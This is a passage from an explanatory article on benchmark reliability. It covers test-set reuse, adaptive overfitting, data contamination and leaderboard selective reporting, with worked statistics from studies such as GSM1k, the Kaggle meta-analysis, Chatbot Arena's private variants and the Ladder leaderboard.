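Yadav and Bottou take this as a sign that reuse does make test sets less reliable, though much less than people feared. Reuse may not explain the whole increase. The error rate of k-nearest neighbours, which labels a digit by comparing it with similar training digits, rose from 2.95% to 3.19%. LeNet-5's rose by about as many percentage points, although k-nearest neighbours has little to tune. In relative terms, however, the increase was only 8%, compared with 43% for VGG-11, so tuning could explain some of the difference. The split was also not fully random, because nearly half the official test digits are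 a consecutive block written by only 48 people.

Yadav and Bottou also explain why a test set can keep ranking models correctly after its scores have become unreliable: when two models are tested on the same digits, the luck they share cancels out of the comparison. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits defeating only the first and 10 defeating only the second. We can then be 95% confident that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 planned comparisons. But after just 50 experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the first classifier's error rate is 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second's 1.7%.

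Language benchmarks gave a similar result. In SQuAD, a system reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a question by picking out a few words. The F1 score measures how well those words overlap with the accepted answers. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested more than 100 systems from the public leaderboard on 7,938 newly written questions. The questions covered 48 articles from the same list that the SQuAD team had sampled, using the text of each article from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out.

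Scores on the old and new questions differed by 1.5 F1 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of systems. Some of this difference is probably due to chance in which articles were chosen, because the old test set's 9,533 questions cover only 46 articles. If scores on questions about the same article have a correlation of just 0.02, the difference between two such sets has a standard error of about 1.3 points for a score near 80%.

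The slope was 0.92, so an improvement of 40 points on the old questions went with about 37 on the new ones. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, since the points followed a straight line and growing overfitting should flatten the curve among the best systems. A slope below 1 is still consistent with a small effect. Changing the source of the passages had a much larger effect, lowering average scores by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Researchers have since rebuilt tests for large language models in a similar way, producing sets such as GSM1k for school mathematics.

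### Kaggle's hidden leaderboards

Kaggle competitions have a hidden test set. The organisers usually split the test items at random into a public and a private part and release all of them without answers. Competitors submit predictions for every item, without knowing which part it is in, and see only their public score. The private scores appear after the deadline and decide the winner.

The random split rules out distribution shift. No one has to recreate a labelling procedure from old documents, and one competition can supply thousands of submissions. But a random split cannot reveal a fault that both parts share. If every photograph comes from one hospital, a model that relies on that hospital's equipment will do well on both parts.

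*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. For each of these, it plotted private against public accuracy for all submissions and for the top 10% by public score, which should be the most overfitted.

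In the four largest of these competitions, which had between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions, private accuracy rose steadily with public accuracy. Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private scores differed by about one point in two competitions. The private scores were higher in a speech-recognition competition, while the public scores were higher in the Allstate competition, which asked competitors to predict insurance purchases.

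The Allstate deviation is small but probably not due to chance. The public part had 59,657 items and the private part 139,199, so at an accuracy of 55% the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.24 points. Choosing the top 10% of equally good, independent submissions would raise their average public score by only about 0.4 points. Competitors may have adapted slightly to the public items, or the split may not have been quite random.

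For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues also calculated the probability that dividing its mistakes at random between the two parts would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the four competitions, too many were small. The excess was largest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among each team's first submissions, which is the order overfitting would produce. But many submissions are near-copies, so a chance difference in one model can produce hundreds of small probabilities, and with test sets this large even trivial differences are statistically significant.

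In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points. Across all 34, the difference was positive as often as it was negative. Five competitions had larger positive differences. The organisers of one confirmed that its split was not random. Another had about 4,000 items, all from the brain recordings of seven people. Of the other three, one had a public part of 90 items, and two had private parts of 209 and 100 items.

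Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers and conclude that there was little sign of substantial overfitting. Excluding the three smallest sets is debatable, because theory predicts the largest optimism gaps when the public set is small. The conclusion therefore holds mainly for large test sets, and they suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. They do have one good argument for the exclusion, which is that the gap in these competitions shrank among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have made it grow. A score on a private part of 100 items also has a standard error of up to five points, and every submission shares that error, so a large average gap can be due to chance.

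These averages also leave out most of the winner's luck, so the top public submission can have a much larger optimism gap. For example, nearly 2,000 people took part in a 2014 competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in simulated physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results peaked sharply at the settings it chose, but its private results did not. The team finished eighth, so its model was still among the best.

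Hidden test sets are sometimes too small to show whether reuse has caused overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search-engine benchmark whose organisers ran every entry on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. With the benchmark's own type of labels, the public leader's expected rank on the private queries was third or fourth, depending on the metric, but that drop could easily be chance with so few queries.

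*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study covering 15 years of competitions, is consistent with the general picture. It finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though both can vary considerably. It does not repeat the statistical tests, so it adds little evidence on how much of the remaining difference comes from reuse.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, has no fixed test set. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site rates the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses. Since the prompts keep changing, developers cannot tune against the same items for years. They can still test many versions and publish only the best result, so the dispute over the site concerns selective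 reporting, not the reuse of items.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined votes from January to March 2025 and counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated a developer who tests several variants and keeps the highest rating. One part of the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, and another puts it at about 50 points for 20 variants. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

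LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The site's operators ran their own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they argue that the larger figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and that real differences in quality are counted as bias. Testing 50 different models and releasing the best one does find a better model, which is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

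The earlier formula for equally good candidates supports the operators' figure. After 3,000 votes between two evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points on the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high. With fewer votes, the overestimate is larger. The identical copies had 95% margins of error of roughly 21 points, and the best of 27 ratings with that much uncertainty would also be about 21 points too high. As the operators point out, the 17-point difference between the copies was well within the expected noise, but a developer can still gain from that noise by picking the copy with the higher rating.

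LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. If the rating weights all votes equally, 3,000 new votes added to the first 3,000 would roughly halve an 11-point gain. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena also planned to label the released model's rating "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after release.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew they could test many variants. The operators reply that their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could do the same, capacity permitting. The programmer Simon Willison criticised their first response for skipping what he saw as the main point, that companies could quietly withdraw the lower-scoring variants. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every result,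 including those of private variants, which would let readers see how many variants a developer had tested to get a rating.

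## Which patterns separate overfitting by reuse from harder items, leaked answers and noise?

A developer's tuned prompt scores 80% on her 500 visible questions and 72% on 2,000 new questions that somebody else wrote. Tuning may have caused the eight-point gap, but the new questions may be harder, the model may have seen the old ones in training, or she may have recorded one lucky run. These causes would produce different results if she changed the number of tries, the number of questions or the system. Each row below describes one cause acting alone.

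| Cause | Gap after more tries | Gap with a larger visible set | Gap for a system never tuned on the visible set | Most useful sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting by reuse | Grows | Shrinks | None on average | Later, more heavily tuned systems gain less on fresh items than on visible ones |
| Harder fresh items | No direct change | No change | Its score falls too | The gap disappears if the two sets match in difficulty |
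| Contamination | No change | No change if the same share of items leaked | Depends on its training data | The gain disappears when someone rewords the items |
| Noise in a single run | Grows if she reports the best run | Shrinks | None on average | The winner's score falls on any retest, even on the same items |
| Practice on the task format | No gap | No gap | No gap | The gain carries over to fresh items but not to another format |

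The easiest check is to rerun the prompt on the same 500 questions. If the score falls to 76%, a lucky run probably accounts for about half the gap.

On a public benchmark, reuse and contamination are hard to tell apart by a model's release date. Every year developers try more systems on the benchmark, and more copies of its questions reach the web pages that companies use as training data, so a larger gap for newer models fits both explanations. The developer can separate them in her own experiment by keeping the model fixed, so that its exposure to the questions stays the same, and varying only the number of prompts she tries.

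### Subtracting the effect of harder questions

Suppose the developer still has her first prompt, which she wrote before she saw any scores.

| Prompt | Visible questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| First | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Tuning can't explain the first prompt's gap. If the new questions cost both prompts the same number of points, tuning added $8 - 5 = 3$ points to the visible score. In symbols, let $G$ be a system's gap, $O$ its optimism gap and $H$ the number of points it loses because the new questions are harder. Then, apart from noise,

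$$G_{\text{tuned}} - G_{\text{untuned}} = O_{\text{tuned}} + (H_{\text{tuned}} - H_{\text{untuned}}).$$

Both prompts run on the same model, so any boost from contamination should also mostly cancel when their scores are compared. It would not cancel in a comparison between two different models.

If the prompts disagree on 20% of the questions in each set, the three-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions in each set, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

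The calculation also fails when the bracket is not zero, which is often the case. In the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues used for images, harder items lower $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ by the same amount for every system. If that amount is 0.25, a system at 90% falls to 85%, one at 60% falls to 50%, and one at 5% falls to 3%, all without any overfitting. If the tuned system starts at 90% and the untuned one at 60%, subtracting the untuned system's drop from the tuned system's gives −5 points, enough to hide five points of real overfitting. If they start at 60% and 5%, the same subtraction gives +8 points, which looks like serious overfitting.

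She should therefore pick an untuned system with a similar score, or do the subtraction on the transformed scale. The first prompt's score fell by 0.14 on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale. Adding 0.14 to the tuned prompt's transformed score on the new questions and converting back to a percentage gives 76.5%, so the estimated optimism gap is 3.5 points instead of 3.

Sometimes neither method works. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* compares models on two sets of programming tasks. Their scores lie within 30 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro but spread over 70 points on the newer DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE and, if the 30-point range is right, at most 69% on SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the two models is therefore at least 40 points wider on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that contamination of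 the older benchmark may have inflated some models' scores, but longer tasks could produce the same pattern. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 20-step task 67% of the time, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes it about 1% of the time.

### Slopes and rankings

As Recht and colleagues acknowledged, inflating every score equally changes neither the ranking nor the slope of new scores against old ones. Suppose three systems have population scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, and reuse has added three points to each visible score. The visible scores are then 63%, 73% and 83%, but the ranking is still correct and the slope is still one. The plot would look the same if there were no overfitting and the new items were harder, lowering every system's score by three points.

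Equal inflation is plausible when competitors copy one another. If they all start from one published training recipe whose inventors tuned it on the visible test set, every later system inherits some of the recipe's chance fit to that set.

The slope can be near one even when better systems overfit more. With the difficulty shift of 0.25, the three systems score about 50%, 61% and 72% on new items. Against their true scores on the old source (60%, 70% and 80%), the slope is 1.11. If reuse also inflates the visible scores by zero, one and two points, the visible scores become 60%, 71% and 82%, and the slope falls to 1.01. Random splits like Kaggle's avoid this problem.

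### GSM1k, a rebuilt mathematics test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their results are dated because they tested models available by July 2024, but the study is a good example of how to apply these checks.

GSM1k contains 1,205 new problems that paid writers produced without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that took a specified number of steps, so that the new set had a similar mix of step counts. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the problem was dropped if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every review. Another 170 were then removed to match the size of GSM8K's answers, because language models make more errors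 with large numbers.

People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. They picked out the one GSM1k problem among five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests GSM1k is not much harder, though 14 annotators are too few to detect a small difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models whose training data predated GSM8K, but these were too weak to be a useful control. The largest version of GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the GSM8K problems and 0.7% of the new ones. Under the model of skill and difficulty, a shift that lowered the score of a system at 75% by nearly nine points would lower GPT-2's by only about half a point.

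Stronger models give a better comparison. Grouping the paper's individual results by family gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Family | Models | Average gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 5.3 | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
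| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 | −3.8 to 0.6 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −2.2 to 0.9 |

Most of these gaps have a standard error of between one and two points. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k. (The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-sided, which would raise the count to 22.)

Harder problems can't easily explain the largest gaps. The score of Math-Shepherd, a small Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, fell from 82.6% to 75.4%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model started at almost the same score but fell only from 81.7% to 80.6%. Their drops differ by 6.1 points, with a standard error of at most about 2.2. Llama 3 may have gained something from GSM8K too, in which case Math-Shepherd's score was inflated by more than 6.1 points.

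To test whether memorisation caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract reports this figure as $r^2$, but it is the correlation itself. Its square is 0.13, so the link is fairly weak. It is also ambiguous, because a model trained on GSM8K's public training problems might assign a higher probability to test problems in the same style without having seen them.

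Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models were also exceptions. They had almost no gap, although they assigned the problems a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K score. The second practice would be overfitting by reuse, but the study could not test for it without records of how many versions each developer had tried.

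### How exposure changes scores

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored close to those trained on none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to between 0% and 0.04%, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

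The probability that a model assigned to the reference solutions rose much sooner, after even a single copy. Exposure can therefore raise these probabilities before it raises the score, which may explain the Llemma models' results.

*The Contamination Paradox* explains why leaked benchmark text can have a large effect on some models and a negligible effect on others. It treats the effect as a response to a dose, where the dose is benchmark text as a share of all training text, so the number of copies alone does not determine the effect. The response also depends on the model's size. A hundred copies of the MATH test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the training text for the largest model in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. One copy among ten trillion tokens would be about one part in seven million. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra training on fresh text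 weakened the effect of the copies.

Rewording is a less reliable test for strong models. The small models could solve almost nothing without recalling answers, so they failed on the new problems. A strong model may have memorised every GSM8K answer and still solve the new problems by reasoning. The small gaps for GPT-4 and Claude therefore don't show that their training data were free of leaked answers.

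### Signs of leaked tests in current models

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had memorised some of the solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

The closest recent counterpart to GSM1k is *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder, and the comparison includes no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

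Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test set and their answers. Across many prompts, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems word for word with the correct final answer. The other three models reproduced at most 5.1%. Tuning against scores would not produce this, because a score does not contain the text of the questions.

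To estimate how much the leak raised ERNIE's score, Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced item wrong. This lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. The correction is too harsh, because a model might have solved many of those items without having seen them.

The GSM8K figures allow a milder interpretation. ERNIE scored 91.2% on the benchmark and 17.2% after the correction. Since 19.9% of the problems had not appeared in its output, it must have solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the ones it had reproduced. If it had solved the reproduced problems at the same rate as the others, its score would have fallen by about five points instead of 74. The true effect could be larger, because ERNIE may also have memorised problems it didn't write out, so testing it on new problems would give a better estimate.

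Qin and colleagues also checked whether models knew what was in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests on nine of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and some matches may be good guesses. For example, when prompted separately about one task, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test used for a four-part chorale, but a model could have learned standard ranges from music textbooks.

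### Practice on the format of a test

A model can also improve on a benchmark by practising the kind of task it contains, without seeing any test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models. They modelled each one's accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

plus noise, where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

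They then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

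So much extra training might also have erased other differences between the models. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the format of the questions. The ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. Newer models had almost no advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The reverse change on MMLU reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is the better explanation.

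Fresh multiple-choice questions would not expose this kind of gain, because the models have become better at answering them. Whether the gain matters depends on how the model will be used. A developer whose customers type open questions should test the system on open questions, since a higher multiple-choice score may not reflect more knowledge.

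## Why is the measured damage usually smaller than the worst case?

A majority vote of 1,000 random answer sheets can inflate the score on 10,000 yes-or-no questions by ten points. Researchers have scored far more than 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle competitions showed little sign of overfitting that large.

Most developers aren't trying to exploit the test set, and their candidates tend to differ in real quality. In the random searches, for example, choosing by validation accuracy often gave the same configuration as choosing by test accuracy. Adaptive tuning could still overfit a test set by accident, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why it rarely overfits by much. More than one may apply to the same benchmark.

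### Models that make the same mistakes

Choosing among similar candidates inflates a score less than choosing among unrelated ones, because luck that they all share doesn't affect which one scores highest. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet models. Across all 2,145 pairs, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%.

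At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6. By the earlier formula, the chance gap is then about 36% smaller than for independent models.

Mania and colleagues also used similarity to improve the guarantee for candidates fixed in advance. The standard argument adds up each candidate's chance of getting a misleading score, as if no two candidates could be misleading together. Let $D_i = S_i - P_i$ be the error in candidate $i$'s visible score. For any $t \ge 0$,

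$$\Pr(\text{some } D_i \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; \Pr(D_1 \ge \varepsilon - t) + \sum_{i=2}^{k}\Pr(D_i \ge \varepsilon \text{ and } D_1 < \varepsilon - t).$$

If candidate $i$ nearly always agrees with candidate 1, its score is unlikely to be far too high unless candidate 1's score is also too high. This makes the terms in the sum smaller than in the standard argument.

By the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough for 257,397 models of this accuracy to all score within one point of their population scores, with 95% confidence. Taking the 85% agreement into account raises the number of models about fourfold. Because the error grows very slowly with the number of models, this is equivalent to keeping the original number and narrowing the one-point margin by only about 5%.

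Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and that the models make independent errors on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million models, which is equivalent to a margin about 16% narrower. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption isn't exactly true. All 66 models got the same 4.7% of the images wrong, which would practically never happen if their errors on hard images were independent. The researchers argue that this extra agreement probably makes the true number even higher.

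When models are similar, the chance gap shrinks more than the guarantee's margin does, because the margin must also cover the luck the models share. That shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together.

Automated searches also produce similar models. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, an automated method that adapts the design of a neural network, on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them agreed on 97.5% of images. Models this accurate would agree on about 94% of images even if their errors were independent, because both are usually right. The correlation between their errors is again about 0.6.

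This is good evidence that similarity reduces the gap in ordinary tuning, but weaker evidence about the adaptive worst case. Mania and colleagues prove that the worst-case error could grow like $\sqrt{\sqrt{k}/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$ if the candidates fall into few enough groups of near-copies. This condition must hold for every candidate a developer might have tried in response to any possible scores, but the DARTS experiment covers only models the search actually tried, so it can't confirm the condition.

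### Many possible answers

The majority vote is much less effective when each question has many possible answers. With 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of a random sheet has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 1,000 possible answers per question, as in ImageNet, it is only 0.03 points, so lucky sheets beat the average by much less. The votes are also split among more answers. If a competitor submits 500 random sheets, then for about 61% of the questions, no sheet has the correct answer.

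Feldman and colleagues worked out how the worst case depends on the number of answers, $m$, for an analyst who starts with no knowledge of which are correct. Ignoring constants, the largest possible inflation is at most

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{nm}},\ \frac{k\log n}{n}\right\}.$$

While the first term is larger, an analyst needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many tries to reach the same inflation. Feldman and colleagues also designed an efficient attack, a vote that gives more weight to answer sheets with better scores, and proved that it inflates the score by at least the order of $\sqrt{k/n}/m$. In their simulations with 100,000 questions, the attack needed about 16 to 20 times as many tries when there were ten times as many possible answers.

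The upper bound is less reassuring for ImageNet than it looks. With 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, the second term dominates after about five tries, and that term doesn't depend on the number of classes. After 500 tries, the full bound still allows an inflation of about 22 points. Feldman and colleagues describe an attack that comes close to the second term, but it needs an impractical amount of computation.

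Their practical attack did much less damage. They used a standard ImageNet model with 75.1% accuracy to guide the guesses and scored 5,200 sheets:

| How the attacker used the model | Inflation |
|---|---|
| Treated its confidence in each class as a starting guess | 0.4 points |
| Also changed only the 10,000 least confident answers | 1.4 points |
| Also chose only between its two favourite classes | 3.0 points |

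Having many possible labels gives less protection as the attacker rules out wrong ones. An image may have 1,000 possible labels, but if a good model has narrowed them to two, the attack works nearly as well as it does on yes-or-no questions.

This explanation also applies only to attacks that combine information from many scores. When a developer picks the best of 100 fixed prompts, the gap due to chance depends on how often the prompts are right, not on the number of possible answers. Prompts with 70% accuracy produce the same gap on yes-or-no questions as on questions with 1,000 possible answers, if the correlation between their errors is the same.

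### Learning only from improvements

A developer can't exploit scores that she never sees or never uses. Blum and Hardt designed a competition leaderboard, the Ladder, that shows competitors only clear improvements. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and follows the same procedure for every submission.

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the visible set.
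2. If it beats the best announced error rate by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and announce it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

Suppose a competitor submits sheets of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the step is one point. Her first announced score will probably be 50%. To change it, a later sheet has to score more than 51%, which happens about once in 44 tries. The next change requires more than 52%, which happens about once in 30,000. Nearly every submission gets the same reply, so she can't tell which sheets to flip before the vote.

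To see how much the Ladder reveals in total, note that the best announced score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times. A complete record of $k$ replies therefore only needs to list when each improvement happened and what the new score was, which takes about $(1/\eta)\log_2(k/\eta)$ bits. A union bound over all possible records gives a sampling error of order $\sqrt{\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$, and the step size adds an error of up to $\eta$. Smaller steps reveal more information, while larger steps make the scores less precise. With the best compromise, the error is at most of order

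$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's 95% error bound is about 16 points with the best step size. With exact scores, the bound for adaptive submissions would be 68 points. The Ladder's bound is still loose, but it rises only to about 19 points after a million submissions. It covers only the best score so far.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Their attack biased its scores only slightly, whereas scores from Kaggle's usual method quickly became inaccurate. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. That competition had little overfitting, so the comparison could show whether the Ladder did any harm but not whether it helped.

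Most benchmarks publish exact scores, so the Ladder's rules can explain their continued reliability only if researchers act as though those rules applied. A researcher who only checks whether a new model beats the record, and forgets about the model if it doesn't, learns little more than she would from the Ladder. Many developers learn much more because they compare near misses or read the questions a model got wrong with a particular prompt.

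Analysts may also do less damage because they forget old results. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied "natural analysts", whose choices depend more on recent results than on old ones. Bertran and colleagues explain that such analysts fall between those who ignore the scores and those who exploit them as fully as possible, so the guarantees for them are better than in the worst case. A majority vote over 1,000 sheets gives the first score as much weight as the last, so somebody who gradually forgets old scores can't construct it. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, call the idea interesting but untestable as a claim about researchers, and add that it gives no advice on how to avoid overfitting. The idea may also describe AI agents poorly, since the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments kept a written log of every attempt.

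### How many bits reach the final system?

The argument for the Ladder counts how much the scores can reveal. A similar argument counts how much of that information ends up in the final system. Suppose the visible set can influence the system only through a message of $B$ bits, and the rule for turning messages into systems was fixed before anyone drew the set. There are at most $2^B$ messages, so there are at most $2^B$ possible systems. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the visible score differs from the population score by at most

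$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A 10-bit message can pick out one of 1,024 fixed candidates, so the 95% margin on 500 questions is about ten points, as it was for 1,000 fixed candidates. With a 100-bit message, the margin is 27 points on 500 questions and 2.7 points on 50,000.

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. A developer might score 5,000 models, but if someone who never saw the scores could rebuild the winner from a short note, only the length of the note matters. The formula limits the gap but does not show that it is zero. For example, someone who tried 100 random seeds and kept the one with the best score could pass on that seed in seven bits, and the rebuilt system would have the same inflated score.

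#### A reader who slept through the research

The length of a note depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. They call this reader "informed but unbiased" and compare him to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for years in the story. The note can be shorter because he is an expert, and he cannot have learned anything from the test set because he knows no later work.

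He understands an instruction to use momentum because researchers knew about this training technique before ImageNet existed. Researchers invented batch normalization later and may have adopted it partly because it improved benchmark scores, so the note needs about 100 bits to explain it.

Arora and Zhang wrote such notes for two well-known ImageNet models. They converted equations and network designs into graphs and counted the bits needed to write them down. They counted English text in two ways, at one bit per character and at ten bits per word. They also made separate estimates for readers who already knew AlexNet's procedures and readers who didn't, because AlexNet's developers had mostly worked with an earlier edition of the dataset.

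The table gives their lowest and highest estimates. An answer counts as an error if the correct label is not among the model's top five guesses.

| Model | Visible error | Shortest note | Maximum population error | Longest note | Maximum population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% | 980 bits | 10.35% |

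The optimism gap is therefore at most 2.8 to 5.1 points, depending on the model and how one counts the bits. Arora and Zhang used a tighter version of the simple formula above that uses the low error rate. For ResNet-152's shortest note, the simple formula would give 5.5 points instead of 2.9.

These limits are much more useful than the adaptive worst case, which gives no guarantee after tens of thousands of tries. But they still allow ResNet-152's true error to be about twice its visible error, and are far too wide to show which model is better. They also rely on judgement about what the imaginary reader would understand, because nobody can give him the note and check whether he rebuilds the model.

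### Can an AI agent rebuild a model from 32 tokens?

Bertran and colleagues ran a similar test with a real reader. Agents can be reset, so a new one has no information about a previous search beyond what its instructions contain. Their experiments used three Claude Opus agents with different roles.

1. The *explorer* trained models and tuned them using scores on a visible set, for up to several hundred rounds.
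2. The *compressor* read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. The *reproducer* received that description and the training data, and trained its own model. It could not see the explorer's code, its records or the visible set.

They used eight datasets. Five were for classification tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, and recognising images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three involved a language model, an image generator and a reward model. Most visible sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, and each had a holdout set of the same size.

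#### Short descriptions

Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor and a reproducer tried to match it. With a limit of 32 tokens, the reproducers succeeded at 38 of these 41 checkpoints, failing at two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens produced the same number of successes.

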